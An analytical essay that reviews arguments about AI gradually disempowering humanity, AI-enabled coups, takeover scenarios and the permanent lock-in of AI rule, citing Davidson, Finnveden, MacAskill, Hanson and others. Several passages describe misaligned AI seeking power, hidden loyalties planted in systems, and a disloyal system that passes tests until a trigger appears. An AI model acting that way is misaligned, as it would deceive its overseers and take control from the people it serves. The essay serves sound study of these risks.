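A hypothetical democracy raises 100 units of revenue a year, with 70 from taxes on wages and on what workers buy, and 30 from firms. Twenty years later, firms run largely by AI do most of the work. Revenue is still 100 units, but 10 now come from workers and 90 from firms.

This shift depends on AI making most human labour nearly worthless, which might not happen. Customers might still prefer human nurses and teachers, the law might require human judges, or AI might make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

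The next inference is that the state would neglect people whose taxes it no longer needed. Suppose bad schools or an epidemic reduced workers' output by a tenth. This would cost the treasury 7 units under the old system and 1 under the new one, so the financial reason to prevent it would be only a seventh as strong. But governments don't look after people only for revenue. Most rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. The inference fails if elections and courts still bind the government.

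Legal limits might not bind a government for long if AI replaced the people who could refuse to carry out illegal orders. This would require the state to automate its police, army and civil service with AI systems that obeyed the government even when it broke the law. A state could avoid the problem by keeping enough people in these posts, or by using AI systems that put the constitution above any minister's orders. It is unclear whether a state would do either while rival states were automating faster.

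The firms would also gain influence over the state. If five of them paid the 90 units equally and one left, the government would lose 18% of its revenue, so any of the five could demand favourable laws by threatening to leave. Yet the firms would still need land, electricity and legal protection. Several states could agree on a common tax, or the government could buy shares and collect dividends.

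Even if every inference so far held, people would still rule the country, as an oligarchy of the ministers and the firms' owners. AI would rule only if they too lost control of the systems that act in their name.

This argument depends on five inferences, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them: that labour loses its value, that the state neglects workers, that votes lose their influence, that firms become dominant, and that the owners and ministers lose control. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be about 33%. At 60% each, it would be about 8%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out other routes to the same outcome. The theory of gradual disempowerment also implies that the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

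### Whether owners and officials would lose control

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, finds the final step least convincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that most people could lose their power but sees little reason to think that everyone would. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition from newly made copies could drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and people could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Human owners would hire AI to invest for them, so they would not fall behind for lack of skill.

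Davidson makes a similar point about politics. A few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, these leaders could ask truthful and extremely capable advisers whether they were about to lose control. They would have strong reasons to prevent it and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson complains that the theory lacks a concrete account of how people in this position would lose their power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

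Defenders of the theory reply that people can hold power formally without having it in practice. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Human shareholders could likewise own companies in name but have almost no say in how they are run. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income to fall back on if the state stops protecting her shares.

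The royal example supports only part of this reply. It shows that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, but English kings lost their power in open conflict. Parliament fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled when an army invaded and his own subjects turned against him. If human owners lost power in the same way, this would look more like a takeover than like gradual disempowerment.

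A better reply is that "aligned" can mean different things. An AI system in a ministry might be loyal to the minister or to the ministry as an institution. If all government systems were loyal to the head of state, they would make a dictatorship possible, and citizens and officials would have good reason to resist that design. Systems loyal to institutions might correctly refuse a minister's improper orders, and over time ministers might do little except sign documents. The leaders Davidson describes keep control only if someone has the authority to change what the systems are loyal to and understands them well enough to see when that is necessary.

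The leaders would also have to cooperate. Davidson thinks this should be easy because they would face the same dilemma repeatedly, so each side could punish the other for breaking an agreement. Punishment works only if each side can detect cheating. A government can count a rival's missiles from space, but it might struggle to find out how many of the rival's command decisions AI makes. Aligned AI might help by making inspections more reliable. How well such agreements could work is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

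Much of the disagreement is about how well aligned AI systems would be. Badly misaligned systems might seize power, while very well-aligned ones would warn people and help them keep control. Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from these outcomes when AI systems don't plot against anyone but don't fully serve people's interests either. Davidson doubts that this middle state would last, because people would set millions of AI systems that think more than a hundred times faster than humans to work on alignment. Fairly well-aligned systems would help make later ones better aligned, while systems that sabotaged the work would already be seeking power.

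Davidson also makes the strongest case he can for the other side. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of states compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for particular markets. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. People who profit from giving AI more freedom adopt ideologies that justify it, and come to see nothing wrong with an AI spending resources on worthless aims of its own. A cautious minority keeps some of its wealth, but its share shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still only perhaps plausible. The scenario requires alignment to remain imperfect, competition to prevent coordination, and most people to prefer not to hear the truth, all until nobody can undo the result.

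A slow process would at least give people time to react, and Davidson suggests that much of the work on the problem could wait until its effects are clearer. But the early effects might be ambiguous. Christiano expected people to become richer for a while, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was going wrong. The extra time would help only if people had a way to notice the problem.

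### Policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) might also help to explain how leaders could keep their authority but lose the ability to use it. Sahoo proposes that AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would strengthen policy myopia, the tendency of governments to attend to visible crises and neglect less visible dangers. Governments would then move from one emergency to the next and delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation would seem too slow. The experts who could have questioned those decisions would leave or lose their skills, which would make still more delegation seem sensible.

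Sahoo puts part of this into two equations:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

Dₜ = f(Sₜ, 1/Cₜ)

C is human capacity, the ability of institutions to challenge and change what AI recommends. D is the share of decisions they delegate to AI. U is 1 in a year when capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise, and S is the degree to which AI amplifies attention to crises. The function f rises with S and falls as capacity grows, though Sahoo doesn't specify its form. In the main version of the model, full delegation destroys 8% of capacity each year (δ = 0.08) and disuse another 9% (α = 0.09). An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would have about 6% of its capacity left after 15 years.

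Sahoo reports that capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years if the rate of loss is much lower, and 8 to 12 years if it is higher. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay the outcome by several years but don't prevent it. Every run reaches the same endpoint, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the result is robust.

But the equations guarantee that endpoint. The number in brackets can never be more than 1, so capacity can never rise, and it stays level only in years when institutions delegate nothing and keep their skills in use. Real institutions also hire and train people. If they rebuilt 5% of their missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 23% of its original level instead of falling towards zero, even with full delegation and constant disuse. The model can't show whether 23% would be enough to regain control.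 Sahoo also reports that a thorough redesign of institutions would let capacity recover, though neither equation contains a term that could produce a recovery.

The evidence for the rates is also weak. Sahoo bases the 8% figure partly on a decline in the British prison service after privatisation, but the book cited for this dates from 1989, three years before Britain's first privately run prison opened. One of the sources for the loss of skill through disuse is a psychology paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As a historical test, Sahoo uses US federal spending on prevention, which reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since $150 billion was only about a twentieth of the 2007 budget. A real fall in such spending would be consistent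 with policy myopia, but it would be little evidence of whether officials could still overrule an AI.

Sahoo gives no equations for other parts of the theory, such as the claims that AI systems would preserve the values of the period in which people built them and that decline would spread between the economy, politics and culture. The model has only one measure of capacity and doesn't separate these domains. It also assumes that crises are amplified, although Sahoo criticises other proposals for making the same assumption. The equations therefore make the idea more precise but give little independent reason to believe it.

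The most useful part of the paper may be its list of warning signs. The theory predicts that officials will challenge AI recommendations less and less often, even where they have a formal right to do so, and that specialists in prevention will leave their jobs sooner. Researchers could measure both. Sahoo's remedies include protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI would be faster. These remedies would be worth considering even if the paper's equations were wrong, because Smith's worry about constant deference to AI doesn't depend on the equations.

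### Resistance and conflict

The one-way decline in Sahoo's equations is an example of a wider problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that theories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it. For example, people who lose their jobs or independence may organise, strike, vote for restrictions or rebel. Jedlička accuses these theories of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

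Jedlička gives examples of workers who resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide loss of power is unlikely, because the European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and the Chinese government tightly controls companies.

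This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but weaker evidence that people would keep control. The British government suppressed the Luddites and mechanisation continued, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Strikers have power because employers need their labour, and AI might remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an AI-equipped security service could contain a revolt. Jedlička thinks they pass over the possibility of conflict too quickly, but he doesn't show that the rebels would win.

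A single large country that kept humans in charge of its government would prevent a worldwide loss of control and give others an example to follow. But Christiano expected states that automated more slowly to fall behind economically and militarily, and fear of this could persuade cautious governments to automate too. Much would depend on how large an advantage full automation gave, and whether a state could get most of it while people still made the main decisions.

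### Takeovers and coups

Open conflict could also let someone seize power suddenly. In an AI takeover, the new rulers would be AI systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the usual argument as a series of premises. The premises are that people will be able to build and afford powerful AI systems that pursue goals, that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

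The premise about seeking power needs more support than it usually gets. As Bales pointed out, the fact that power is useful for many goals doesn't show that people would end up with less of it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that AI systems would have to care so little about the consequences that they would completely disempower humanity to gain power. A system with even a moderate concern for people might not do so. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a takeover likely if human-level AI is misaligned, but holds that establishing this would ultimately take extensive empirical evidence.

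*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group of people could use AI to take over a state and rule it themselves. Conspirators have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can stop them by refusing, but AI systems in those roles might not refuse. A leader could build systems that are loyal only to him, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the government later buys, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves. The same loss of dependence on people drives gradual disempowerment, but in a coup someone exploits it on purpose.

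*Misalignment or misuse?* describes a dilemma in which making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it seizes power for itself but also makes it more useful to a dictator. One way to reduce both risks would be to build systems that obey lawful orders and refuse to help anyone take power illegally. The people who defined "lawful" would then have great influence, and someone would have to check that the systems had no hidden loyalties.

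A successful human coup could also lead to AI rule. Plotters who couldn't trust many people would have to rely on AI systems they had few means of checking. If those systems were misaligned, the coup might give them control of the state.

### The dispute over inevitability

Some critics think the larger mistake is to treat any of this as likely. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, disputes the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and calls such forecasts "politics masked as predictions". He notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both warned of catastrophe while building the technology. In his view, these warnings make AI executives look like humanity's indispensable guardians and help to justify huge investments, light regulation and concentrated power. He thinks they also draw attention away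 from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs.

O'Sullivan is right that a forecast can influence what it predicts. If politicians believe that nobody can stop AI from taking over government, they have little reason to try, and their inaction makes the forecast more likely to come true. Ball made a similar complaint about fatalism within the industry. Jedlička compares a self-fulfilling forecast to a rumour that ruins a sound bank, but he thinks the expectation of superintelligence could instead provoke enough opposition to delay or prevent it. He calls such a turning point a "social singularity".

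The claim that AI could take power can still be true even if it suits AI companies, so it needs an answer on its merits. Companies could also profit from persuading the public that their products pose no serious danger, and many people who warn about AI want stricter regulation than the companies do.

O'Sullivan's contrast between present harms and speculative catastrophes also fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because that theory is largely about problems he wants people to take seriously: lost jobs, unaccountable companies and weakened democracy. The theory doesn't require a superintelligence, only AI that is cheaper and better than people at most of the work on which institutions depend. It also doesn't imply that the outcome is inevitable, since Kulveit and colleagues call for research and new forms of governance to prevent it.

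The strongest case that rule by AI is inevitable rests on competition. A company that refuses to automate may lose its customers, and a country that refuses may lose a war, so even people who dislike the idea of AI rule could feel forced to contribute to it. Restraint by a single company or country may therefore be futile, but collective restraint may still be possible. Governments have agreed to ban biological weapons and to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although the Soviet Union secretly violated the weapons ban for years. AI would probably be harder to restrict than either, because it is more profitable and easier to hide.

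## Arguments about whether AI rule could become permanent

Human governments do not last forever, because leaders die, soldiers change sides, rivals invade and new inventions upset the balance of power. If AI rule were just as fragile, people who had lost control of their society might regain it by waiting. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that waiting could fail. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

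### What the argument claims

Assuming AGI exists, Finnveden and colleagues make three claims. People could store detailed values or goals far into the future without losing any information. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AI systems that would understand those goals and competently pursue them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep operating for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

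The goals could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons, honouring a particular religion or doing whatever a group of founders would have wanted. Even if people chose the goals, AI systems would rule once they decided what the goals required and nobody could overrule them.

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this is feasible. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never change, and that most people may come to agree about what is good after thinking for long enough. They also expect that developing AI with the right stabilising features could take some time after AGI arrives, but they don't think it would require superintelligence.

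They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the intended values. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by forbidding change altogether. To last trillions of years, it would have to move into space before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. This judgement is about what someone could build, not how likely any actual government is to last that long.

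Finnveden and colleagues also define lock-in differently from Ord. Ord considers a feature of civilisation locked in when it is almost impossible to change, while they consider it locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen sharply. Under their definition, an AI government that could easily change its goals, but was certain never to do so, would count as locked in. They acknowledge the drawback that a thoughtful society might also count if it had reflected for so long that it was unlikely to change its views.

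### Storing values

Written rules can survive for thousands of years, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. With AGI, founders could store a mind that could answer such questions for them. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

In a computer, such a mind is a long string of bits, each of them a 0 or a 1, and hardware faults occasionally flip one. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a bit and compares them once a day. At each check, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The institution accepts the majority value and resets all three copies to it. It makes a mistake only if at least two copies are wrong at once. With p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of this is

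3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 330 billion. A single copy would last about 2,700 years on average before an error, whereas the three copies together would last about 900 million. With five copies, the chance of even one mistake in a billion years would be about 4 in a million.

A mind has vastly more than one bit, but real hardware is also far more reliable than this. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve a petabyte, about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, for a billion years. The reply used an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day for ordinary computer memory. Three copies of each bit would still leave a million or more errors, but five would give a 99.99% chance of none. Keeping five such sets in different places, in case of earthquakes or accidental deletion, would bring the total to 25 times the original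 storage. A civilisation would struggle to store all its data this way, but could easily store the minds of a few decision-makers.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But a software fault could corrupt every copy in the same way, and a majority vote would not detect it because the copies would still agree. If there were also a one-in-a-billion chance of such a fault at each check, the error rate would be more than 300 times higher than calculated, and extra copies would not reduce it.

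### Interpreting them

Error correction can make a program run exactly as written, but the program may still reach conclusions that its founders would have hated. For example, a program might have the goal of keeping major decisions democratic. If, centuries later, some citizens are digital minds that can copy themselves a million times before an election, somebody has to decide whether every copy gets a vote, even though the stored goal hasn't changed.

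Finnveden and colleagues would leave this to the stored mind. The institution would start a fresh copy, brief it on the facts and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A fresh copy would have had no time to drift from its original values, though the briefing might sway it. The institution could therefore start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and have them discuss the case.

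A panel of copies of one mind would remove accidental differences between the judges but not the mistakes they share. If three independent judges each had a 10% chance of misreading a case, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot would tend to all make the same mistake, so the majority would be wrong close to 10% of the time.

A reader in the online discussion imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. Its AI systems accept a clever but wrong argument for a more efficient method, and none of them catches the error because they all share the same flaw in reasoning. The civilisation then devotes itself to producing something other than pleasure without noticing. The reply broadly accepted this. A careful civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different minds review it, but nobody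 knows how reliable the result would be.

Drift is also hard to distinguish from learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some tests. One is whether a less informed copy of the mind, given an accurate summary of what a more informed copy now wants, would be sure that the more informed copy had broken a rule they both meant to keep. Another is whether the verdict depends on something the mind considers irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. If an argument kept failing these tests, a cautious institution could shield its systems from that argument. It could go further and ban philosophy, or even halt all technological progress to prevent unfamiliar situations.

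The same reader doubted that a society could keep developing technology without doing philosophy, since new technology often raises philosophical questions. The reader also thought that feasibility was the wrong thing to measure if the only feasible method meant losing 99% of the future's potential value. Finnveden and colleagues can fairly reply that they never called the method desirable. But the size of the loss gives ambitious rulers a reason not to use the method, and it shows how much people could lose if a ruler did. A regime that kept its values fixed by forbidding thought would be a clear case of Bostrom's permanent stagnation.

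An institution that allowed moral inquiry might be unable to keep its original values. If careful reflection leads minds from many starting points to the same moral conclusions, all institutions that reflect would eventually hold much the same values. A wide variety of values could then last only among institutions that refused to reflect.

### Whether AI systems would keep their values

An AI system cannot govern while it is in storage. Systems that run ministries and command armies have to keep learning, and learning might change what they want. If a system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never altered, protecting that file would be enough to prevent this. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and rules of thumb that experience can change, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI values may be similar. Even a fixed goal depends on concepts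 that may also change. For example, a system that has to protect "people" could come to understand that word differently.

They reply that an institution can be more stable than its members. It could reset most systems to a tested state at frequent intervals. Systems that needed long experience, such as researchers, could work under copies of themselves that had spent much less time on the subject and had to approve each new design. Most systems would not need to share the institution's values, only to want what a central group of interpreters wanted and to ask when unsure.

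Testing has limits because a disloyal system could behave well in every situation its testers could simulate. For example, it might wait until someone showed it the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise before acting disloyally. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising systems whenever something unprecedented happens and inspecting their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to avoid. But they base this on a list of plausible engineering methods, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

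Finnveden and colleagues also argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. A dominant institution could use AI of roughly human ability, and could run slow and expensive safety checks because it could forbid rivals to use anything faster. However, an institution would have these advantages only once it was dominant. While still competing with rivals, it might have to use systems it had not had time to check. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if developers deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, it may be too late to solve it afterwards.

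In that case they expect misaligned AI to rule the world. They don't discuss whether its rule would be stable. The AI would have the same means of storing its goals, but it would also have to make sure its successors shared them, which is the problem its human makers had failed to solve.

### Why past regimes fell

Finnveden and colleagues argue that past regimes fell for reasons that might not apply in future. One reason is that rulers die and their successors want something different. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems do not age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. But they also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who estimated that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing. If that is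 right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality alone would not make a regime last.

AI could have a larger effect on coups and revolutions. If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and police, rebels would have to defeat the regime's forces because they could no longer persuade them to desert.

Foreign rivals are harder to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Japan had almost abandoned guns but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Only a world government, or something similar, would end such influences. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a large enough part of the world could create one if it wanted to.

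New technology has also favoured new values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and made hierarchy more acceptable, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. These changes would stop at technological maturity, when there was nothing important left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think new technology could stop threatening a regime much sooner, because no invention is likely to let a powerless group overthrow a government that already dominates the world.

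AI would directly address the death of rulers and the disloyalty of their forces. It would end the danger from foreign powers and new inventions only if one power, or a stable group of powers, already controlled the world.

### A government without rivals

The last part of the argument therefore assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce as many reliably loyal AI systems as it likes, and wants to stay in charge. Such an institution resembles what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

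A dominant institution would not depend on people's work, so it would only have to stop them from attacking it. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. But Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to bring much cheaper computing and much greater wealth. If the price fell to a hundredth of its 2022 level, the surveillance would cost $7 trillion a year.

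They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might not need to censor ideas, since citizens who disagreed with it could not threaten it. Their main doubt is about hacking, because a single attack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised system but could not in a decentralised one.

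Natural disasters would be a smaller danger. Ord estimates the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give a civilisation as vulnerable as today's about a million years on average. An AI civilisation should last longer because AI systems don't catch diseases or need food. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are a global danger mainly because their dust could block sunlight and kill crops for several years, and a prepared AI civilisation could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy. Aliens might be strong enough to overthrow it, but according to models that Finnveden and colleagues cite, humanity's successors probably won't meet any for billions of years.

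The argument depends heavily on the assumption of dominance. Unsurprisingly, nobody could overthrow an institution that had all the power, an unlimited supply of loyal servants and a determination to keep both. Finnveden and colleagues make the important further point that no known feature of physics or computing would cause such an institution to collapse from within. They say much less about how an institution could become dominant.

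### Other routes to permanence

MacAskill thinks lasting control is possible even without a world government. A single country could have AI systems enforce its constitution and then hold on to its share of world power. Two rival countries could also sign a permanent treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police systems would obey it.

A balance of power could last if defence were much easier than attack. In the past, such periods ended when someone invented a better way to attack, but at technological maturity there would be nothing left to invent. MacAskill thinks defence could have this advantage in space, where a star system might be nearly impossible to conquer. Whoever claimed the stars first, or bought them at auction, could keep them indefinitely. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes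 or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so the stars might be claimed soon after a rapid advance in AI.

The ability to design new minds could make force unnecessary for keeping power. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose their desires. A regime that created its own citizens could design them to approve of it, and would then not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, each generation might pass on its values so successfully that nobody was left to question them. People may also become able to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, or social pressure could lead ordinary people to give themselves an unshakeable loyalty to the prevailing morality. This would matter in the long run if these people stayed in power for a very long time.

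Concentrated power makes this more dangerous. A dictator could reflect carefully or give up power, but would face no pressure to listen to opposing views. MacAskill also thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. That worry applies less clearly to AI rulers, whose characters would depend on how people had trained them.

A regime could become permanent even if it lacked the means to last for ever when it took power. If leaders could secure their rule for 10 years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that kept doubling the period it secured would need 17 successful steps to last a million years. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the regime would complete all 17 only about 42% of the time. Its odds would be better if each step made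 the next more likely to succeed, which is plausible if the regime keeps improving its AI and eliminating rivals. Permanent rule could therefore become unavoidable long before anyone had the technology for it.

### Decay and competition

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) responds to an earlier version of MacAskill's case. Hanson, an economist, argues that immortality does not produce stable values or control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Even a group of immortals could change direction as alliances within it shifted, and many immortals could compete with one another. Hanson thinks permanent control could arise in only one of MacAskill's scenarios, where a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he considers that scenario unlikely.

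In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson adds that large systems tend to decay. As programmers adapt software to new needs, its parts become entangled and each further change gets harder, until it is easier to start again. Legal systems also become more complex and rigid, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones. Industries and ecosystems avoid this decay because new competitors replace the parts that fail. Hanson suspects that a world government would not be renewed in this way, though he says the question needs study. More recently, he has written that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find better ways to adapt.

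Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer. Software decays largely because people keep changing it, so an institution could avoid this decay by restoring its original systems and limiting change in the world around them. But stability would again require stagnation. To grow and explore, the institution would have to adapt, and it could then become entangled in the way Hanson describes.

A government can also decay without collapsing. Engineers throw out an old program because they can write a new one, and an ageing firm loses customers to younger firms. A world government with no rivals might become rigid and wasteful but stay in power because nothing could replace it. Hanson himself warns that a world government might entrench itself against all resistance. Values can also outlast the regime that imposed them. Napoleon adapted the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code more than a thousand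 years after Justinian died, and his conquests spread it across Europe. MacAskill is more concerned with the persistence of values than of any particular regime, so evidence that governments fall weakens his argument less than it may seem to.

Competition is a more serious obstacle to permanent AI rule. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, asked what would happen if several immortal rulers with conflicting values kept fighting. The reader expected natural selection among them to leave the future about as predictable as the evolution of life on Earth. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a respondent to a similar point conceded that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in, but said the rivals might instead agree on a permanent compromise or each be safe behind strong defences. The respondent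 admitted that this was hard to argue for and rested partly on the lack of a convincing case for any other outcome.

MacAskill wants humanity to delay irreversible decisions until it has thought carefully about its values. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he warned that locking in today's best guesses could preserve errors that nobody can yet see. But in his book *What We Owe the Future*, he accepts that preventing a worse lock-in may require locking in some institutions. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to restrain competition during a long period of reflection could also make itself permanent. He expects values to converge much sooner under such a power than under open competition.

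### Change without a return to human rule

Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, treated permanence as a weak point in his case that this may be the most important century in history (Karnofsky 2021, *Weak point in “most important century”*). He argued that technology could remove most causes of social change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor everything that happens. Governments might even lose the desire to improve society as less remained to improve. He thought competition between societies was the cause most likely to remain. He was far from confident in this reasoning, and thought that most of his wider case would stand without it.

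He describes three possible futures. In one, governments choose what to lock in. In another, military competition continues and predictably favours the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, until they fill the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. In the third, society remains open and unpredictable, perhaps because people took deliberate steps to keep it that way.

Competition may therefore prevent a permanent regime without saving humanity's potential. If AI governments overthrew one another every thousand years, no regime would be permanent, but people would never regain their influence. Hanson's arguments give reason to doubt that any one ruler would last, but people would benefit from a ruler's fall only if they were still alive, organised and strong enough to take advantage of it. Karnofsky makes the related point that even if nothing were ever locked in, this century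 could be humans' last chance to shape the transition from a world run by people to one run by something very different.

Turnover among AI rulers would still affect the value of the future, because some later rulers might care about people or choose to restore human influence. A single permanent ruler with bad goals would rule out that possibility. A succession of AI governments could therefore end human control permanently while removing only part of the future's expected value.

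### From feasible to likely

Even if permanent AI rule is possible, someone would have to want it and be able to bring it about. Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why someone might want it. Some past dictators apparently wanted lasting influence, and even people with generous aims might want to protect liberty or prevent a catastrophic war forever. If AGI made society very rich, stability would cost only a small share of its wealth. AGI might also make events move so fast that human leaders had to stabilise the world to keep their power, or even survive, for their own lifetimes. MacAskill adds that it would be odd for leaders to secure their power for ten years and then decline to extend it.

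Finnveden and colleagues think getting rival powers to agree is a much bigger obstacle than cost. AI might make agreement easier, because rivals could jointly build systems that enforced a compromise and neither side could later corrupt. But each side would still need a way to detect cheating.

Lock-in may become more likely over time. Karnofsky points out that a society that wants to stay open has to resist lock-in in every generation, whereas a few years under rulers who want permanence could end its openness. Similarly, if a society had a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it would almost certainly enter one eventually. This assumes that the chance doesn't shrink towards zero. A society could make it shrink by guarding against lock-in, but its safeguards would themselves have to be very durable.

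MacAskill thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI, will begin within ten years. He also expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or human disempowerment by AI. Both estimates are personal judgements, and the second covers both good and bad outcomes, so it is not an estimate of the chance of permanent AI rule.

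## Models for estimating a loss that lies in the far future

The loss from a transfer of power to AI is the value people could expect the future to have without the transfer, minus the value they could expect it to have with the transfer:

L = E(V without the transfer) − E(V with the transfer).

V is the total value of the future from the date of the transfer. If L is negative, the transfer is a gain. Like Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe, the formula does not specify what makes a future valuable, but it also covers losses too small to count as catastrophes.

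An estimate of the loss has to include the dangers of a future without the transfer. Suppose that without a particular AI government there is a 20% chance of extinction (worth 0), a 10% chance of lasting human tyranny (worth 20), a 30% chance that people later come under some other AI government (worth 60), and a 40% chance of lasting human self-government (worth 100). The expected value is 60. If the AI government made the future worth 50, it would cause a loss of 10. Comparing it only with lasting human self-government would give a loss of 50.

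### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, divide a change in value into three factors that may be easier to estimate separately. Significance is the average value that some feature of the world adds or removes per unit of time. Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event in question. If the feature lasts for a time T after the event, and the event has lengthened its life by ΔT and changed total value by ΔV, then

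significance = ΔV/ΔT, persistence = T, contingency = ΔT/T,

and the product of the three is ΔV. The product is true by definition, because everything except ΔV cancels. Its use is to show which quantities someone has to estimate.

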